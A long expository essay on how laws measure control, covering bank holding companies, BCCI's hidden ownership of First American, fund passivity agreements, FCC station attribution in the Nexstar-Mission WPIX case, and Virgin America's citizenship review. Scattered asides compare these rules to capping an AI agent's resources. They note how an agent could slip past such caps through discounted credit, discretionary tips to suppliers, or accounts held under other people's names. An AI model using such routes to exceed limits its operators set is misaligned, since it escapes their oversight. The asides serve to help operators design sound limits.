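The 1956 Act covered only companies that controlled two or more banks. A company that controlled one bank, however large, could run any other business. In 1968 First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, set up a parent company to use this freedom, and other large banks soon did the same. By 1970 there were more than a thousand single-bank holding companies, and their banks held roughly a third of the country's commercial bank deposits.

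Congress brought them under the Act in 1970, but the same amendments opened another gap by defining a bank as an institution that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. A company could therefore buy a bank, sell off its commercial loans, and keep the checking accounts and consumer lending without becoming a bank holding company. Gulf and Western, a conglomerate that owned Paramount Pictures, did this with a California bank in 1980. Sears and Merrill Lynch also came to own such "nonbank banks".

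The Federal Reserve tried to close this gap in 1984 by reading "demand deposits" and "commercial loans" more broadly. In *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Reserve had gone beyond the words of the statute, which only Congress could change. Congress did so in 1987, when it extended the definition to almost any bank with federal deposit insurance. By then companies had set up well over a hundred nonbank banks, though these held only a small share of the banking system's assets. The owners could keep them, but Congress limited each bank's asset growth to 7 percent a year. It also left an exemption for certain state-chartered industrial banks, which commercial companies can still own.

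Both gaps existed because the Act did not apply to what the companies controlled, so even a perfect test of control would not have closed them. Everyone knew that First National City's parent controlled its bank, and Gulf and Western did not hide its control of the bank in California. The gap for single-bank companies involved much more money, although Congress had created it openly by writing "two or more banks" into the Act.

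### BCCI and First American

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) hid its control of a group of American banks. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972 with money from the Gulf and ran it from London through companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. In 1977 and 1978, four of BCCI's Middle Eastern clients bought shares in Financial General Bankshares, a group of banks based in Washington. Each bought a little under 5 percent, so none of them filed a Schedule 13D, but together they had about 20 percent.

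The SEC sued BCCI, Abedi and the clients in March 1978 for failing to report as a group. They settled without admitting or denying the charge, and the clients agreed to offer to buy out the other shareholders. The company they formed to do this would control a bank holding company, so it needed the Federal Reserve's approval.

Officials suspected that BCCI was behind the bid and asked about it at a hearing in April 1981. The investors' lawyer, former secretary of defense Clark Clifford, told the officials that BCCI would have no role in the American company. The investors also assured them that they were not borrowing from BCCI to buy their shares. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase that August, and the investors completed it in 1982. They renamed the group First American and made Clifford its chairman.

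In fact, BCCI had financed many of the shares by lending money to investors who acted as its nominees. It promised some of them that they would not have to repay the loans or bear any losses. The nominees gave BCCI signed transfer forms with the details left blank, so it could move the shares to someone else whenever it chose. BCCI therefore stood to gain from the shares and had the power to dispose of them, although the nominees held legal title. By 1990 BCCI had lent the shareholders roughly $1 billion against about 60 percent of the parent company's shares.

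The Act already covered this arrangement, since it counts shares that a company controls through other people. The Federal Reserve lacked evidence, however. It could examine First American, but the loan files were abroad. No single country supervised all of BCCI, and until 1987 the bank used different auditors for its Luxembourg and Cayman companies.

The evidence came from a criminal investigation. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, began looking into BCCI in 1989 after a tip from Jack Blum, a former Senate investigator. In late 1990 Morgenthau's office told the Federal Reserve about an auditors' report on the loans, and Federal Reserve officials read it in London. The Federal Reserve opened a formal investigation in January 1991 and in March ordered BCCI to give up its First American shares, almost nine years after the purchase.

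By the time regulators in several countries shut BCCI down that July, investigators had uncovered fraud far beyond First American. Later that month the Federal Reserve sought a civil penalty of $200 million over the secret purchase. In December BCCI's liquidators pleaded guilty to federal and New York charges and agreed to forfeit its American assets, worth about $550 million. Because the bank had already failed, any penalty it paid would reduce the money available to its creditors. Clifford and his law partner Robert Altman, the president of First American, said that BCCI had deceived them too. A New York jury acquitted Altman in 1993, and prosecutors did not try Clifford, who was ill.

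Congress responded in 1991 by requiring foreign banks, as well as American ones, to report loans secured by 25 percent or more of a bank's shares. This gives regulators information from the lender, who may have less reason than a nominee to conceal the loan. The requirement would not have helped much with BCCI, which was both the lender and the hidden owner.

### Passivity agreements

The largest shareholders in many American banks are now BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which run funds that track stock indexes. An index fund buys a bank's shares because the bank is in the index, and it buys more as customers put in more money. *Monitoring Covered Fund Complexes' Compliance with Passivity Commitments* (McKernan 2024) cites an estimate that the three firms together held a median stake of 21.9 percent in S&P 500 companies at the end of 2021. Their holdings are public, but there is a dispute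 over whether they use their votes to influence the banks.

A separate law, the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, requires anyone seeking control of a bank to give a regulator 60 days' notice. For the banks it supervises, the FDIC presumes that an investor with 10 percent of a bank's shares controls it if the shares are publicly registered or nobody else holds more. The investor can rebut the presumption by signing a passivity agreement, in which it promises not to influence the bank. Vanguard signed the FDIC's *Passivity Agreement* (2019) and gave similar commitments to the Federal Reserve that year. BlackRock reached its own arrangement with the Federal Reserve in 2020.

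Jonathan McKernan, a Republican member of the FDIC's board, argued in July 2024 that the FDIC was not checking these promises properly. It relied mainly on the firms' own certificates. The FDIC waives its own notice requirement when the Federal Reserve reviews a notice for a bank's parent company. But the Federal Reserve had accepted promises from the fund managers instead of a notice, and in recent years the FDIC had typically not asked for one either. According to McKernan, several firms had proposed raising their stakes in bank parent companies to as much as 24.9 percent and having a representative on the board.

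He wanted firms with stakes above 10 percent either to file a notice or to accept stricter agreements with outside audits. Southall (2024) reported in *In game of chicken with the FDIC, feisty BlackRock refuses to join* that Rohit Chopra, a Democrat on the board, also supported closer oversight and warned against agreements that were "fake paperwork exercises". The FDIC separately proposed a rule requiring notice for more purchases of shares in banks' parent companies, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *FDIC Voices Concern over Bank Holdings of Large, Passive Fund Managers* (2025).

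BlackRock told the FDIC that this rule would harm investors and disrupt the flow of capital. It also said that it complied fully with its agreement with the Federal Reserve and that this agreement already ensured it did not influence banks, according to Fortune's *BlackRock and Vanguard own huge amounts of bank shares* (2025). Vanguard (2024) asked the regulators to act jointly so that investors would face one set of expectations.

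BlackRock reasonably objected to making the same promises twice. But McKernan's main complaint was about verification, and an agreement with another regulator addresses that complaint only if someone independently checks that BlackRock complies.

Vanguard signed the FDIC's *Investor Passivity Agreement* on December 27, 2024. Its funds must together hold less than 15 percent of a bank's voting shares, and each fund less than 10 percent, unless Vanguard files a notice. Vanguard cannot seek a board seat, propose directors, file shareholder proposals, try to influence lending, dividends, prices or staff, or threaten to sell its shares to pressure the bank. It can still vote and talk to managers about proposals, so it keeps some influence. Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the regulator for national banks, had said that the distinctions between voting, stewardship and control "can be blurry",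 according to American Banker's *FDIC, Vanguard reach agreement over large stakes in U.S. banks*.

The new checks are stronger than a yearly certificate alone. Vanguard must report breaches and carry out an internal audit every year. It must take detailed minutes of its meetings with banks' senior managers and directors, and keep those minutes for seven years. It must also hire an outside auditor every third year, but only from December 2027. Either side can end the agreement with 120 days' notice.

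The FDIC asked BlackRock to sign a similar agreement by January 10, 2025, then gave it another month. Unnamed sources cited in American Banker's *FDIC grants BlackRock extension to strike deal on bank control* said the FDIC could open a formal investigation and issue subpoenas if BlackRock missed the new deadline. The deadline passed without a deal. Johnson and Brush (2025), in *BlackRock hopes to end dispute with FDIC over bank stakes*, reported on February 12 that talks were continuing and that the FDIC had set no new date. By then, McKernan and Chopra had left the FDIC's board.

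The Federal Reserve's *Loans to Executive Officers, Directors, and Principal Shareholders of Member Banks* (2026) proposes extending the agency's 2020 scale to Regulation O, which limits a bank's loans to its insiders. If a fund manager owns 11 percent of a bank and 12 percent of an airline, and is the airline's largest shareholder, Regulation O presumes that the manager controls the airline. It therefore restricts the bank's loans to the airline as if they were loans to an insider. Regulators have given fund managers temporary relief from this treatment since 2019.

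Under the August 2026 proposal, the presumption would no longer apply to a fund manager that is not part of a regulated banking group and raises none of the 2020 presumptions of control over a bank. No single fund could hold more than 10 percent of a bank's voting shares, nor could the manager's non-index funds combined. If the manager tried to steer a bank's lending toward companies it owned, it could lose the exemption for all those companies, and the bank's loans to them would then count toward the bank's limits on lending to insiders. A manager with hundreds of holdings would therefore have a strong reason not to influence lending decisions, provided that regulators could detect attempts to do so.

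Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) called the proposal the first comprehensive update of Regulation O since 1979 and noted that the FDIC had also proposed changes to its own insider lending rules. The Federal Reserve extended the comment deadline to November 4, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Reserve Reviews Routine Bank Ownership Changes*. In late November, Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, still listed the changes to Regulation O as a proposal, along with amendments to Regulation Y, which contains the 2020 scale.

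## Ownership limits for television stations

Television companies, like investors in banks, have to keep track of their contracts and loans as well as their votes. The FCC licenses each American station separately, and since 1941 it has limited how many stations one company may own to protect local programming, competition and a variety of viewpoints. A company that has reached the limit can still run another station under contract while a separate company, called a "sidecar", holds the license.

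A company may generally own no more than two television stations in the same local market. A national limit also barred any company from owning stations that together reached more than 39 percent of households with television, until the FCC voted in August 2026 to repeal it.

### Votes, contracts and debt

The FCC counts a station toward a company's total if the company has an "attributable" interest in it. The FCC's *Consent to Assign the License of WADL(TV), Mount Clemens, Michigan* (2024) describes this as a shareholding, office or contract that could give the company significant influence over the license holder. Holding 5 percent or more of the license holder's votes generally qualifies, though certain passive investors, such as insurance companies and investment funds, can hold up to 20 percent without it counting. Officers and directors have an attributable interest even if they own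 no shares.

A contract can also give a company an attributable interest in a station. If a company owns one station in a market and supplies more than 15 percent of another station's weekly programming there, it has an attributable interest in both. In 2014 the FCC applied the same threshold to joint sales agreements, under which one station sells another's advertising. A company that sold more than 15 percent of the weekly advertising time of a second station in its market would have to count that station as its own.

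Counting that rule's adoption, the treatment of such agreements changed six times in seven years. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2016, and the FCC adopted it again a few months later. In 2017, under new leadership, the FCC repealed it, partly because a station usually keeps much of the revenue from advertising that someone else sells for it, and so still has its own interest in what it broadcasts. The appeals court overturned the repeal in 2019, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021, which restored the repeal.

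Under another rule, a company has an attributable interest in a station if its loans and shares together exceed 33 percent of the license holder's total assets and it either supplies more than 15 percent of the station's programming or has another station in the same market. Suppose a license holder has $100 million in assets, and a station group has lent it $30 million and owns $5 million of its nonvoting shares. The loan and shares together equal 35 percent of the assets, so if the group also supplies 20 percent of the programming, the station counts as the group's. If the group had lent only $27 million, its interest would be 32 percent and the station would not count under this rule.

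The FCC adopted the debt-and-equity rule in 1999, partly because broadcasters were combining individually lawful arrangements and gaining more influence than the agency meant to allow. The rule adds debt and equity together but leaves advertising sales, options to buy the station and shared staff out of the total.

Attribution measures how much influence a company could have. The FCC separately determines who actually controls a station, because the Communications Act forbids transferring control of a license without the FCC's consent. It looks at the whole relationship, especially who decides the station's programming, personnel and finances.

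### Half of the households in a market

Under the 39 percent cap, a company could reach up to 78 percent of households. The FCC counted every household in a market if the company's station there used a VHF channel, but only half of them if it used a UHF channel, which means channel 14 or above. Take a company with UHF stations in markets that contain 60 percent of the country's households and VHF stations in markets that contain another 9 percent. Its official reach was

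(0.5 × 60) + 9 = 39 percent,

although 69 percent of households lived in its markets.

The discount made sense when the FCC introduced it in 1985, because analog UHF signals reached fewer homes. Stations finished switching to digital broadcasting in June 2009, and the FCC has since found that UHF channels carry digital signals at least as well as VHF channels. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 but restored it the next year.

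In 2024 the FCC calculated the reach of Nexstar, the largest owner of American stations, at 39.2 percent, which was lawful because the rules do not penalize a company for population growth in its markets. Nexstar reported on its website that it and its partner stations reached more than 68 percent of households. Most of the gap came from the discount rather than the partner stations, because nearly all of the main partner's stations were in markets where Nexstar already had one, and the FCC counts each market only once.

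Anyone who caps an AI agent's resources may face a similar choice. An operator could reasonably count prepaid cloud-computing credit at half its value because the agent can't spend it on anything else. If the provider later let customers transfer their credit, the discount would let the agent control much more than the cap appears to allow.

### WPIX in New York

WPIX broadcasts in New York, the country's largest television market. Mission Broadcasting, a private company with two shareholders, bought the station from E.W. Scripps in December 2020. Nexstar could not have bought it without exceeding the national cap. Instead, it contracted with Mission to run WPIX and supply all its programs. In return, Nexstar kept all of the station's revenue. It also had an option to buy the station.

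In March 2024 the FCC found that Nexstar had apparently taken control of WPIX without permission. Lerman Senter's *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture*, a law firm's summary, sets out the evidence. Mission had the right to replace Nexstar's programs with its own, but the contract discouraged it from doing so and it never did. Mission also did not initiate discussions with Nexstar about the programs or local issues. The station's programs and online marketing carried Nexstar's logo but not Mission's.

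Mission had two part-time employees for WPIX. Nexstar told the public that it hired, promoted and supervised the people who worked there.

The financial evidence was perhaps the strongest. Nexstar took all the revenue, so Mission earned the same however well WPIX did. Mission would have made no profit if Nexstar had used its option to buy the station. Mission had also let Nexstar negotiate the fees that cable and satellite companies pay to carry WPIX. The FCC called this an important sign of control, though not enough by itself.

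The FCC had a second reason for counting WPIX as Nexstar's. Mission had bought the station with a loan that Nexstar guaranteed and backed with its own assets, and the FCC treats such a guarantee as a debt owed to the guarantor, up to the value of the assets. In 2008, FCC staff had decided that a loan guarantee between the same two companies did not count, but they did not mention any collateral in that decision. Since Nexstar also supplied all of WPIX's programs, the debt-and-equity rule applied regardless of who controlled the station.

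The FCC had to learn how the companies had behaved over three years before it could find control, but an official can apply the debt-and-equity rule using only the loan documents and the programming contract. The German rule on cash-settled instruments similarly requires only a reading of the contract.

The FCC proposed penalties totaling $1,837,185. Nexstar and Mission would each pay $612,395 for the unauthorized transfer of control, and Nexstar would pay the same amount again for exceeding the cap. The total was roughly 0.04 percent of Nexstar's yearly revenue of about $5 billion. The order for Mission to sell WPIX within 12 months was more serious. If Nexstar bought the station, it would have to sell enough others to stay within the cap.

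### What the FCC had approved in 2020

Nexstar's main defense was that the FCC already knew about the arrangement. Mission's 2020 application included the terms of the programming agreement and nobody objected, according to Communications Daily's *Nexstar* (2024). Mission Broadcasting (2024) accused the FCC of "revisionist history" and said the full commission had voted to grant it the license. In passages quoted by The Desk, Nexstar argued that the companies had relied on the approval for more than three years and that an agency may not punish people under standards it announces afterward.

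The FCC replied that it had never approved the handover of fee negotiations, which "was not revealed in the Application nor any other filing" (Communications Daily, 2024). It also said that the agreements it did know about could still be evidence of control when it considered the relationship as a whole.

Nexstar has a fair complaint about the programming contract and the option, because if those terms were unacceptable, the FCC could have said so in 2020. But the application could not have shown that Mission would never replace a program or that it would employ only two people part-time. Similarly, an operator who approves an agent's contract with a supplier knows what the contract allows, but not yet whether the supplier will ever refuse one of the agent's instructions.

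Brendan Carr, then a Republican commissioner and now the FCC's chairman, agreed that Nexstar might have too much control over WPIX but warned against undermining companies' reasonable reliance on earlier decisions, according to The Desk. He also pointed out that a notice of apparent liability is not a final decision. The FCC must still consider the companies' replies before it imposes a penalty, and it does not appear to have issued a final order. Repealing the cap would weaken the argument for making Mission sell WPIX, because Nexstar could then apply to buy the station without selling others, but the charge of taking control without permission does not depend on the cap.

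### A second station in Detroit

A month after the WPIX notice, the FCC's Media Bureau had to decide whether Mission could buy WADL in Detroit for $75 million. Nexstar again had no station in the market and no room under the cap. Under the draft contracts, Nexstar would guarantee Mission's bank loans, sell all of WADL's advertising for 30 percent of the revenue, and provide other services for $155,500 a month. Mission could also pay Nexstar a "performance bonus" of any size.

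Nexstar would have an option to buy WADL by taking over its liabilities and paying the greater of two sums. The first was seven times the station's yearly cash flow, minus Mission's debt. The second was Mission's debt, which appeared to include what Mission owed for all its stations. If WADL had a yearly cash flow of $5 million and Mission owed $300 million, the first sum would be $35 million minus $300 million, which is negative, so Nexstar would pay $300 million, just enough to clear the debt. Doubling WADL's cash flow would not change the price, so Mission had no financial reason to improve a station it expected to sell this way.

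The bureau found that the deal broke no individual rule and approved the purchase, but on conditions that addressed the contracts as a group. Nexstar could not finance Mission's purchase or operation of the station, guarantee its loans or hold an option on WADL. Mission had to keep at least 70 percent of the advertising revenue and could not pay an undefined bonus. The bureau said it would otherwise have sent the application to a formal hearing.

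A commissioner who had concurred in the WPIX notice objected, in a statement published by the FCC, that the bureau was either prejudging that case or making new law without authority. This worry about procedure is reasonable, but the conditions avoided one problem with the WPIX case because Mission and Nexstar learned before the purchase what they had to change.

The ban on the bonus matters most for designing a limit. Mission's promise to keep 70 percent of the revenue would have meant little if it could then send that money to Nexstar as a bonus. A limit on what an agent can pay a supplier would have the same weakness if the agent could also give the supplier discretionary tips.

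### Stations in Nexstar's accounts

Nobody has a reliable count of how many stations use such agreements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that the FCC had collected no data on how widely broadcasters used them. The Pew Research Center found joint service agreements in at least 94 of the country's 210 television markets that year, up from 55 in 2011. Danilo Yanich of the University of Delaware compared newscasts in eight markets with such agreements in 2011 and found that stations often shared reporters, scripts or video. Because he chose only markets with agreements, his study doesn't measure how common the agreements are.

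Company accounts record some forms of control without ownership. American accounting rules require a company to include another firm's results in its own if it has a controlling financial interest in that firm, even if it owns none of the shares. The other firm is then called a "variable interest entity". Nexstar's accounts treat 35 stations that belong to other companies as controlled in this sense. One of those companies, Mission, owned 29 stations in 2024, all of which Nexstar ran or helped to run. Nexstar also had its own station in 25 of Mission's 26 markets, all except WPIX's, so most of these arrangements helped it stay within the local limits.

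Nexstar gave investors several reasons for including Mission. It had service agreements with Mission's stations, guaranteed Mission's debts and held options to buy the stations. It also had power over their advertising budgets and sales and, in some cases, over the hiring and firing of sales staff. Nexstar received substantially all of the cash Mission had left after paying its operating costs and debts.

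So Nexstar reported Mission's revenue to investors as part of its own, but WPIX did not count toward Nexstar's national cap. Mission told the FCC that its accounting status was irrelevant because securities law and broadcasting law define control differently. Mission was right about the law. Accounting rules are meant to stop a company from hiding the debts of a firm it supports, while the FCC wants to know who decides what a community sees. A company can bear another's losses without choosing any of its programs.

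But the accounts were still useful evidence, because several of the facts that led Nexstar to include Mission's finances in its own also appeared in the WPIX case. They came from Nexstar itself, which had no reason to understate its control when reporting to investors. The FCC could have used such accounts to find stations worth examining long before it had its own data. Similarly, an operator's records of what its AI agent spends and earns could help identify accounts that the agent runs under other people's names, even if the cap defines control differently.

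### The broadcasters' case

Perry Sook, Nexstar's chief executive, called joint operating and service agreements "vitally important to maintain a competitive media marketplace", according to Communications Daily. WADL, a good example of what he meant, had fewer than five full-time employees, no local news operation and the seventh-highest revenue among Detroit stations. Its owner said running a single station had become increasingly hard. A large group can spread the cost of engineers, accountants and advertising staff over many stations.

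Broadcasters also say the limits are unfair because their largest competitors face none. In CNN's *FCC repeals national TV ownership cap, a win for Trump-aligned broadcasters* (2026), Nexstar compared itself with YouTube, Instagram and Netflix and said old rules had kept local stations from reaching the size they needed. Sinclair (2026), another large station group, said the repeal would give broadcasters "a fighting chance to preserve local news".

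Most of the formal opposition to the WADL deal came from the companies that pay to carry stations. The American Television Alliance, which represents pay-television companies, and NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, warned that Nexstar would use its size to charge more for WADL and that viewers would pay the difference. The groups' members had a financial interest in lower fees, but Nexstar's bargaining power does increase if it can threaten to withhold more stations at once.

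The savings are probably real and may justify letting one company run more stations, but they are not evidence that the stations have independent owners. If anything, the argument depends on the group and its partner operating as a single business. It is therefore a better argument for raising the limit than for leaving a partner's stations out of the count.

### The Nexstar-Tegna waiver

In 2026 the FCC moved toward letting large groups own more stations outright. Nexstar had agreed in August 2025 to buy Tegna, which had 64 full-power stations. The combined company would reach 54.5 percent of households even after the UHF discount, according to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026). On March 19 the Media Bureau waived the national cap and, in 23 markets, the local limit. In return, Nexstar promised to sell six stations, produce more local news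 and offer cable and satellite companies a temporary extension of their existing rates.

The bureau stressed that Nexstar would own 259 stations, less than 15 percent of the country's 1,777 full-power stations. That share makes the company look much smaller than the 54.5 percent figure does, because it counts a station in Houston the same as one in a small town. In 1985 the FCC added a household limit to its limit on the number of stations so that a company could not build a huge audience by buying stations mainly in the biggest cities. A cap on the number of accounts an AI agent may use would have the same fault as a station limit alone if some accounts held far more money than others.

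According to Advanced Television's *Nexstar closes Tegna deal despite objections* (2026), Nexstar completed its $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna within hours of a lawsuit by eight states, and the satellite company DirecTV also sued. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, objected that the bureau had acted without a vote of the commission. According to a statement published by the FCC, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had also challenged the FCC over the lack of a vote.

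In July, at the FCC's request, a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed appeals against the approval, according to Jacobson (2026), in *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*. But in October Nexstar was still in a "hold separate" situation, which means it had to keep Tegna's business apart from its own, according to Jacobson (2026), in *Nexstar Finalizes Its Q3 Earnings Release Plan*. Nexstar therefore owned Tegna's stations but could not merge them into its operations, whereas it had run WPIX for years without owning it.

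### The vote to repeal the cap

On August 6 the FCC voted 2–1 to replace the national cap with a review of each deal. Carr and Olivia Trusty, both Republicans, voted in favor and Gomez voted against. The FCC's July draft, *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), argued that the cap no longer made sense now that the national networks could reach viewers directly online. Larger groups would also have more leverage with the networks whose programs they carry.

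The fixed cap was predictable, though the UHF discount made its results odd. Under the new approach, the result depends on how the commissioners judge the public interest. Carr says this will let the FCC approve good deals and block bad ones. Matt Wood of the campaign group Free Press told CNN that Carr aimed to help companies that President Trump sees as allies. Whatever Carr's motives, a review without a fixed limit gives the FCC's majority more room to favor some buyers over others.

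The legal dispute is about who may change the national ownership limit. The FCC set the first one itself, at three stations. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to raise the limit from 25 to 35 percent of households. The FCC raised it to 45 percent in 2003, and in 2004 Congress made the FCC lower it to 39 percent.

In its draft, the FCC relied on the wording of Congress's instruction to "modify its rules", arguing that an agency with power to modify a rule can modify it again. It also cited a 2002 decision in which the Washington appeals court described the 35 percent figure as only a starting point. In a later ruling in the same case, the court said Congress could have protected the figure by writing it into the statute.

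Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, answered that Congress did protect the figure two years later. The court had called 35 percent a starting point only because the law then required the FCC to review its ownership rules regularly, and the 2004 law exempted the 39 percent limit from those reviews. Congress also barred the FCC from using its power to "forbear" from the limit. Under the Communications Act, forbearance means declining to enforce a statutory provision, so in her view Congress must have thought the limit was statutory. The law also gave any company that exceeded 39 percent by acquiring stations two years to get back under the limit.

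Her reading fits the 2004 law better. Congress would have had little reason to set a permanent deadline for returning to 39 percent if the FCC could abolish the limit whenever it liked. The FCC's best argument is that Congress again ordered a change to a rule rather than banning larger companies itself. Cruz, who does not oppose deregulation, said before the vote that he doubted the FCC could make the change without Congress.

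Opponents challenged the repeal in court in November. A coalition of unions and nonprofit groups, including Free Press and the Writers Guild of America West, asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco to block the repeal while it considers the case, according to TV Tech's *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*. Jacobson (2026) reported on December 1, in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*, that the American Television Alliance and NCTA had filed similar challenges in Washington.

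### Buying stations they already ran

Station groups are now turning some of their contracts into ownership. On August 20 Sinclair moved to buy four stations from a company run by the political commentator Armstrong Williams. Sinclair already operated all four. *Armstrong Williams Signs Off On Sinclair Ownership Conversion* (Jacobson, 2026) described the purchase as the latest in a wave of such deals by Sinclair. By September 28 the FCC had approved the sale of one of the four stations, according to *FCC OKs Sale of Stirk Property Tied To Sinclair Quartet Pluck* (Jacobson, 2026).

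Scripps has also applied to acquire 23 stations from INYO Broadcast Licenses, and in April the FCC asked for comments on the application (FCC, *Media Bureau Establishes Pleading Cycle for Application for Consent*, 2026). Scripps used to own these stations, which are affiliates of its Ion network, and is buying them back for about $54 million (Winslow, *Scripps Completes Acquisition of WTVQ Lexington*).

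These purchases suggest that the groups had used contracts partly because of ownership limits, but they don't show that the national cap was the main reason. Sinclair had already begun a series of deals by August 20, only two weeks after the vote, and a federal appeals court had struck down part of the local limit in 2025, which made it easier to own two stations in one market.

When Sinclair buys a station it already runs, little may change for viewers, but Sinclair then holds the station's license instead of a contract that the FCC may or may not count toward its ownership limits. If the courts restore the national cap, companies that have exceeded it by buying stations could face the two-year deadline in the 2004 law.

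## Limits on foreign ownership

The FCC limits how many stations an American company may own and how much of an American station foreigners may own. Similar limits on foreign ownership apply to airlines, and the government can review foreign purchases in almost any industry. Some of these laws combine an ownership percentage with a judgment about who actually controls the company, while others use only one of the two.

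### Virgin America

Only an American citizen may run a domestic airline in the United States. An airline company counts as a citizen if its president and at least two-thirds of its directors and senior managers are citizens, if citizens hold at least 75 percent of the votes, and if citizens have "actual control" of it. To judge actual control, the Department of Transportation looks at the whole relationship between the airline and a foreigner and asks whether the foreigner has a substantial ability to influence the airline.

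In 2004 Richard Branson's British company, the Virgin Group, began setting up a low-fare American airline, Virgin America. It wrote the business plan, hired executives and arranged for aircraft before looking for American investors. When Virgin America applied for its certificate in December 2005, the American investment company VAI Partners held 75 percent of the votes and British investors held 25 percent. Virgin America reached those figures by giving some shares far more votes than others. Frances Farrow, who ran Virgin's American arm, had 100 shares with 1,545.43 votes each, so about 0.01 percent of the shares carried 13.6 percent of the votes.

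Continental, American, Delta and other airlines opposed the application. They had an interest in keeping out a competitor, but the Department of Transportation accepted many of their arguments and tentatively refused the certificate in its *Order to Show Cause* (2006).

In its order, the department first rejected the 75 percent figure. Funds run by two American investment firms owned about 94 percent of VAI, but much of their money came through Cayman Islands companies or partnerships with foreign members. The department usually classes every company in the ownership chain as either a citizen or foreign, and it treats a limited partnership as foreign if any partner is. It therefore counted VAI, and all of VAI's votes in the airline, as foreign.

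In rare cases the department instead multiplies the ownership percentages along the chain, as it did for Hawaiian Airlines. Suppose a partnership owns 80 percent of an airline and a foreigner owns 2 percent of the partnership. American citizens own 78.4 percent of the airline by multiplication, which is enough, but none of it by the usual method. The department multiplies only when the foreign investors are clearly passive and each has a very small interest, and it thought Branson's role ruled out doing so.

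The order then examined who actually controlled the airline. Branson had appointed the chief executive, Fred Reid, more than a year before the American investors arrived. The airline planned to raise nearly equal amounts from VAI ($88.9 million) and the Virgin Group ($88.4 million), but according to American and Delta, Virgin had so far lent it about $131.9 million and VAI had invested only $10 million. The loan agreements let Virgin veto some of the airline's decisions. The American investors bore little risk until the airline got its certificate, which suggested to the department that Virgin had brought them in to make the airline look American.

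The department put most weight on the Virgin brand license, whose exact terms are confidential. It said that an American airline may license a foreign brand and share revenue with the brand's owner, but must make its own decisions and be able to survive without the brand.

Virgin America replied that the American investors had examined Reid's record before keeping him and that the Virgin loans were temporary. It also accused the Department of Transportation of applying "anachronistic tests". The department had sought comments on a new policy in *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2006) but later withdrew the proposal. The airline still offered to change most of the arrangements. The department tentatively accepted the revised arrangements in March, with extra conditions, in its *Order to Show Cause* (2007), and approved them in May in its *Final Order* (2007).

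| What the department objected to | What it required |
|---|---|
| Foreign money in the American funds | Each fund had to exclude its foreign investors from the airline |
| Virgin chose three of the nine voting directors | Virgin could choose two, and none of the members of the pay committee |
| Branson had chosen the chief executive | Reid had to leave within six months, and could then advise the airline for up to three more |
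| Virgin's loans came with vetoes | The airline had to remove restrictions on matters such as dividends, borrowing and major contracts |
| The license restricted the airline's business | The airline could fly under another name without paying royalties, even in competition with Virgin Atlantic |
| Virgin held 25 percent of the shares | A trustee would vote them, and would follow the other shareholders when Virgin's interests conflicted with theirs |

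A flight attendants' union objected that the airline would not exist without Virgin's money. The department agreed, but said the loans no longer gave Virgin control once the vetoes were gone. The union had a point, because a company that needs more money may defer to its main lender even if the lender has no veto. The department partly allowed for this by requiring the airline to report certain increases in Virgin's stake.

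The US Department of Transportation reviewed Virgin America again and confirmed its citizenship in January 2010, according to CAPA's *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds* (2010). PhocusWire's *Virgin America still a citizen and CEO Cush gets a board seat* reported that the airline agreed during the review to raise new capital from investors outside the Virgin Group. When Alaska Airlines bought Virgin America in 2016, Branson wrote that he could not stop the sale because the department had required some of his shares to be non-voting.

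The department's question about the license would also be useful to ask about an AI agent. If an agent sets a small company's prices, orders its stock and runs its website, the human directors may have every formal power and still be unable to keep the business open without the agent.

### Broadcast licenses and investment review

The Communications Act sets two limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters. Foreigners may own up to 20 percent of a company that holds a broadcast license. If they invest through a parent company that controls the license holder, the limit is 25 percent, and the FCC can let them exceed it. Foreign investors who want a larger stake therefore put a parent company above the license holder and ask the FCC for permission. In 2017 the FCC allowed an Australian couple to take full ownership of a group of radio stations in Alaska and Texas.

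The FCC applies the 25 percent limit to equity as well as votes. In the 1990s Rupert Murdoch, who had become an American citizen, held 76 percent of the votes in the company that controlled the Fox television stations. His Australian company, News Corporation, had only 24 percent of the votes but had supplied more than 99 percent of the capital. The FCC decided in 1995 that this foreign equity exceeded the limit but allowed the arrangement to continue. Both measures were needed to show that nearly all the money was foreign and that an American could outvote the foreign investor.

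The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Its members come from several government departments, and the Treasury leads it (Federal Register, 2026). Its regulations define control as the power to decide "important matters" at a company, whether or not the investor uses that power, and set no percentage threshold. The power can come from a majority or a dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal agreement to act together. Important matters include selling the company's main assets, closing a factory and appointing senior managers.

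Some vetoes do not amount to control by themselves. For example, a small investor can have the right to block a sale of all the company's assets, which keeps the majority from selling them cheaply to a friend. An investor with 10 percent or less is exempt from a review for control only if it is purely passive, so one that bought 6 percent and negotiated a board seat would not be exempt.

Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review some non-controlling investments in companies that handle sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data. A non-voting board observer may be enough to bring an investment under review. The committee's definition of control was broad, but still too narrow to address the government's worry that an investor could learn secrets.

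### Companies owned half or more by sanctioned persons

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses a pure percentage test for companies owned by people under sanctions. If sanctioned persons own 50 percent or more of a company, Americans must freeze its property and generally stop dealing with it, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. Since 2014 OFAC has added together the stakes of different sanctioned persons. It does not apply the rule to a company that sanctioned persons control but own less than 50 percent of, although it can add such a company to the list by name.

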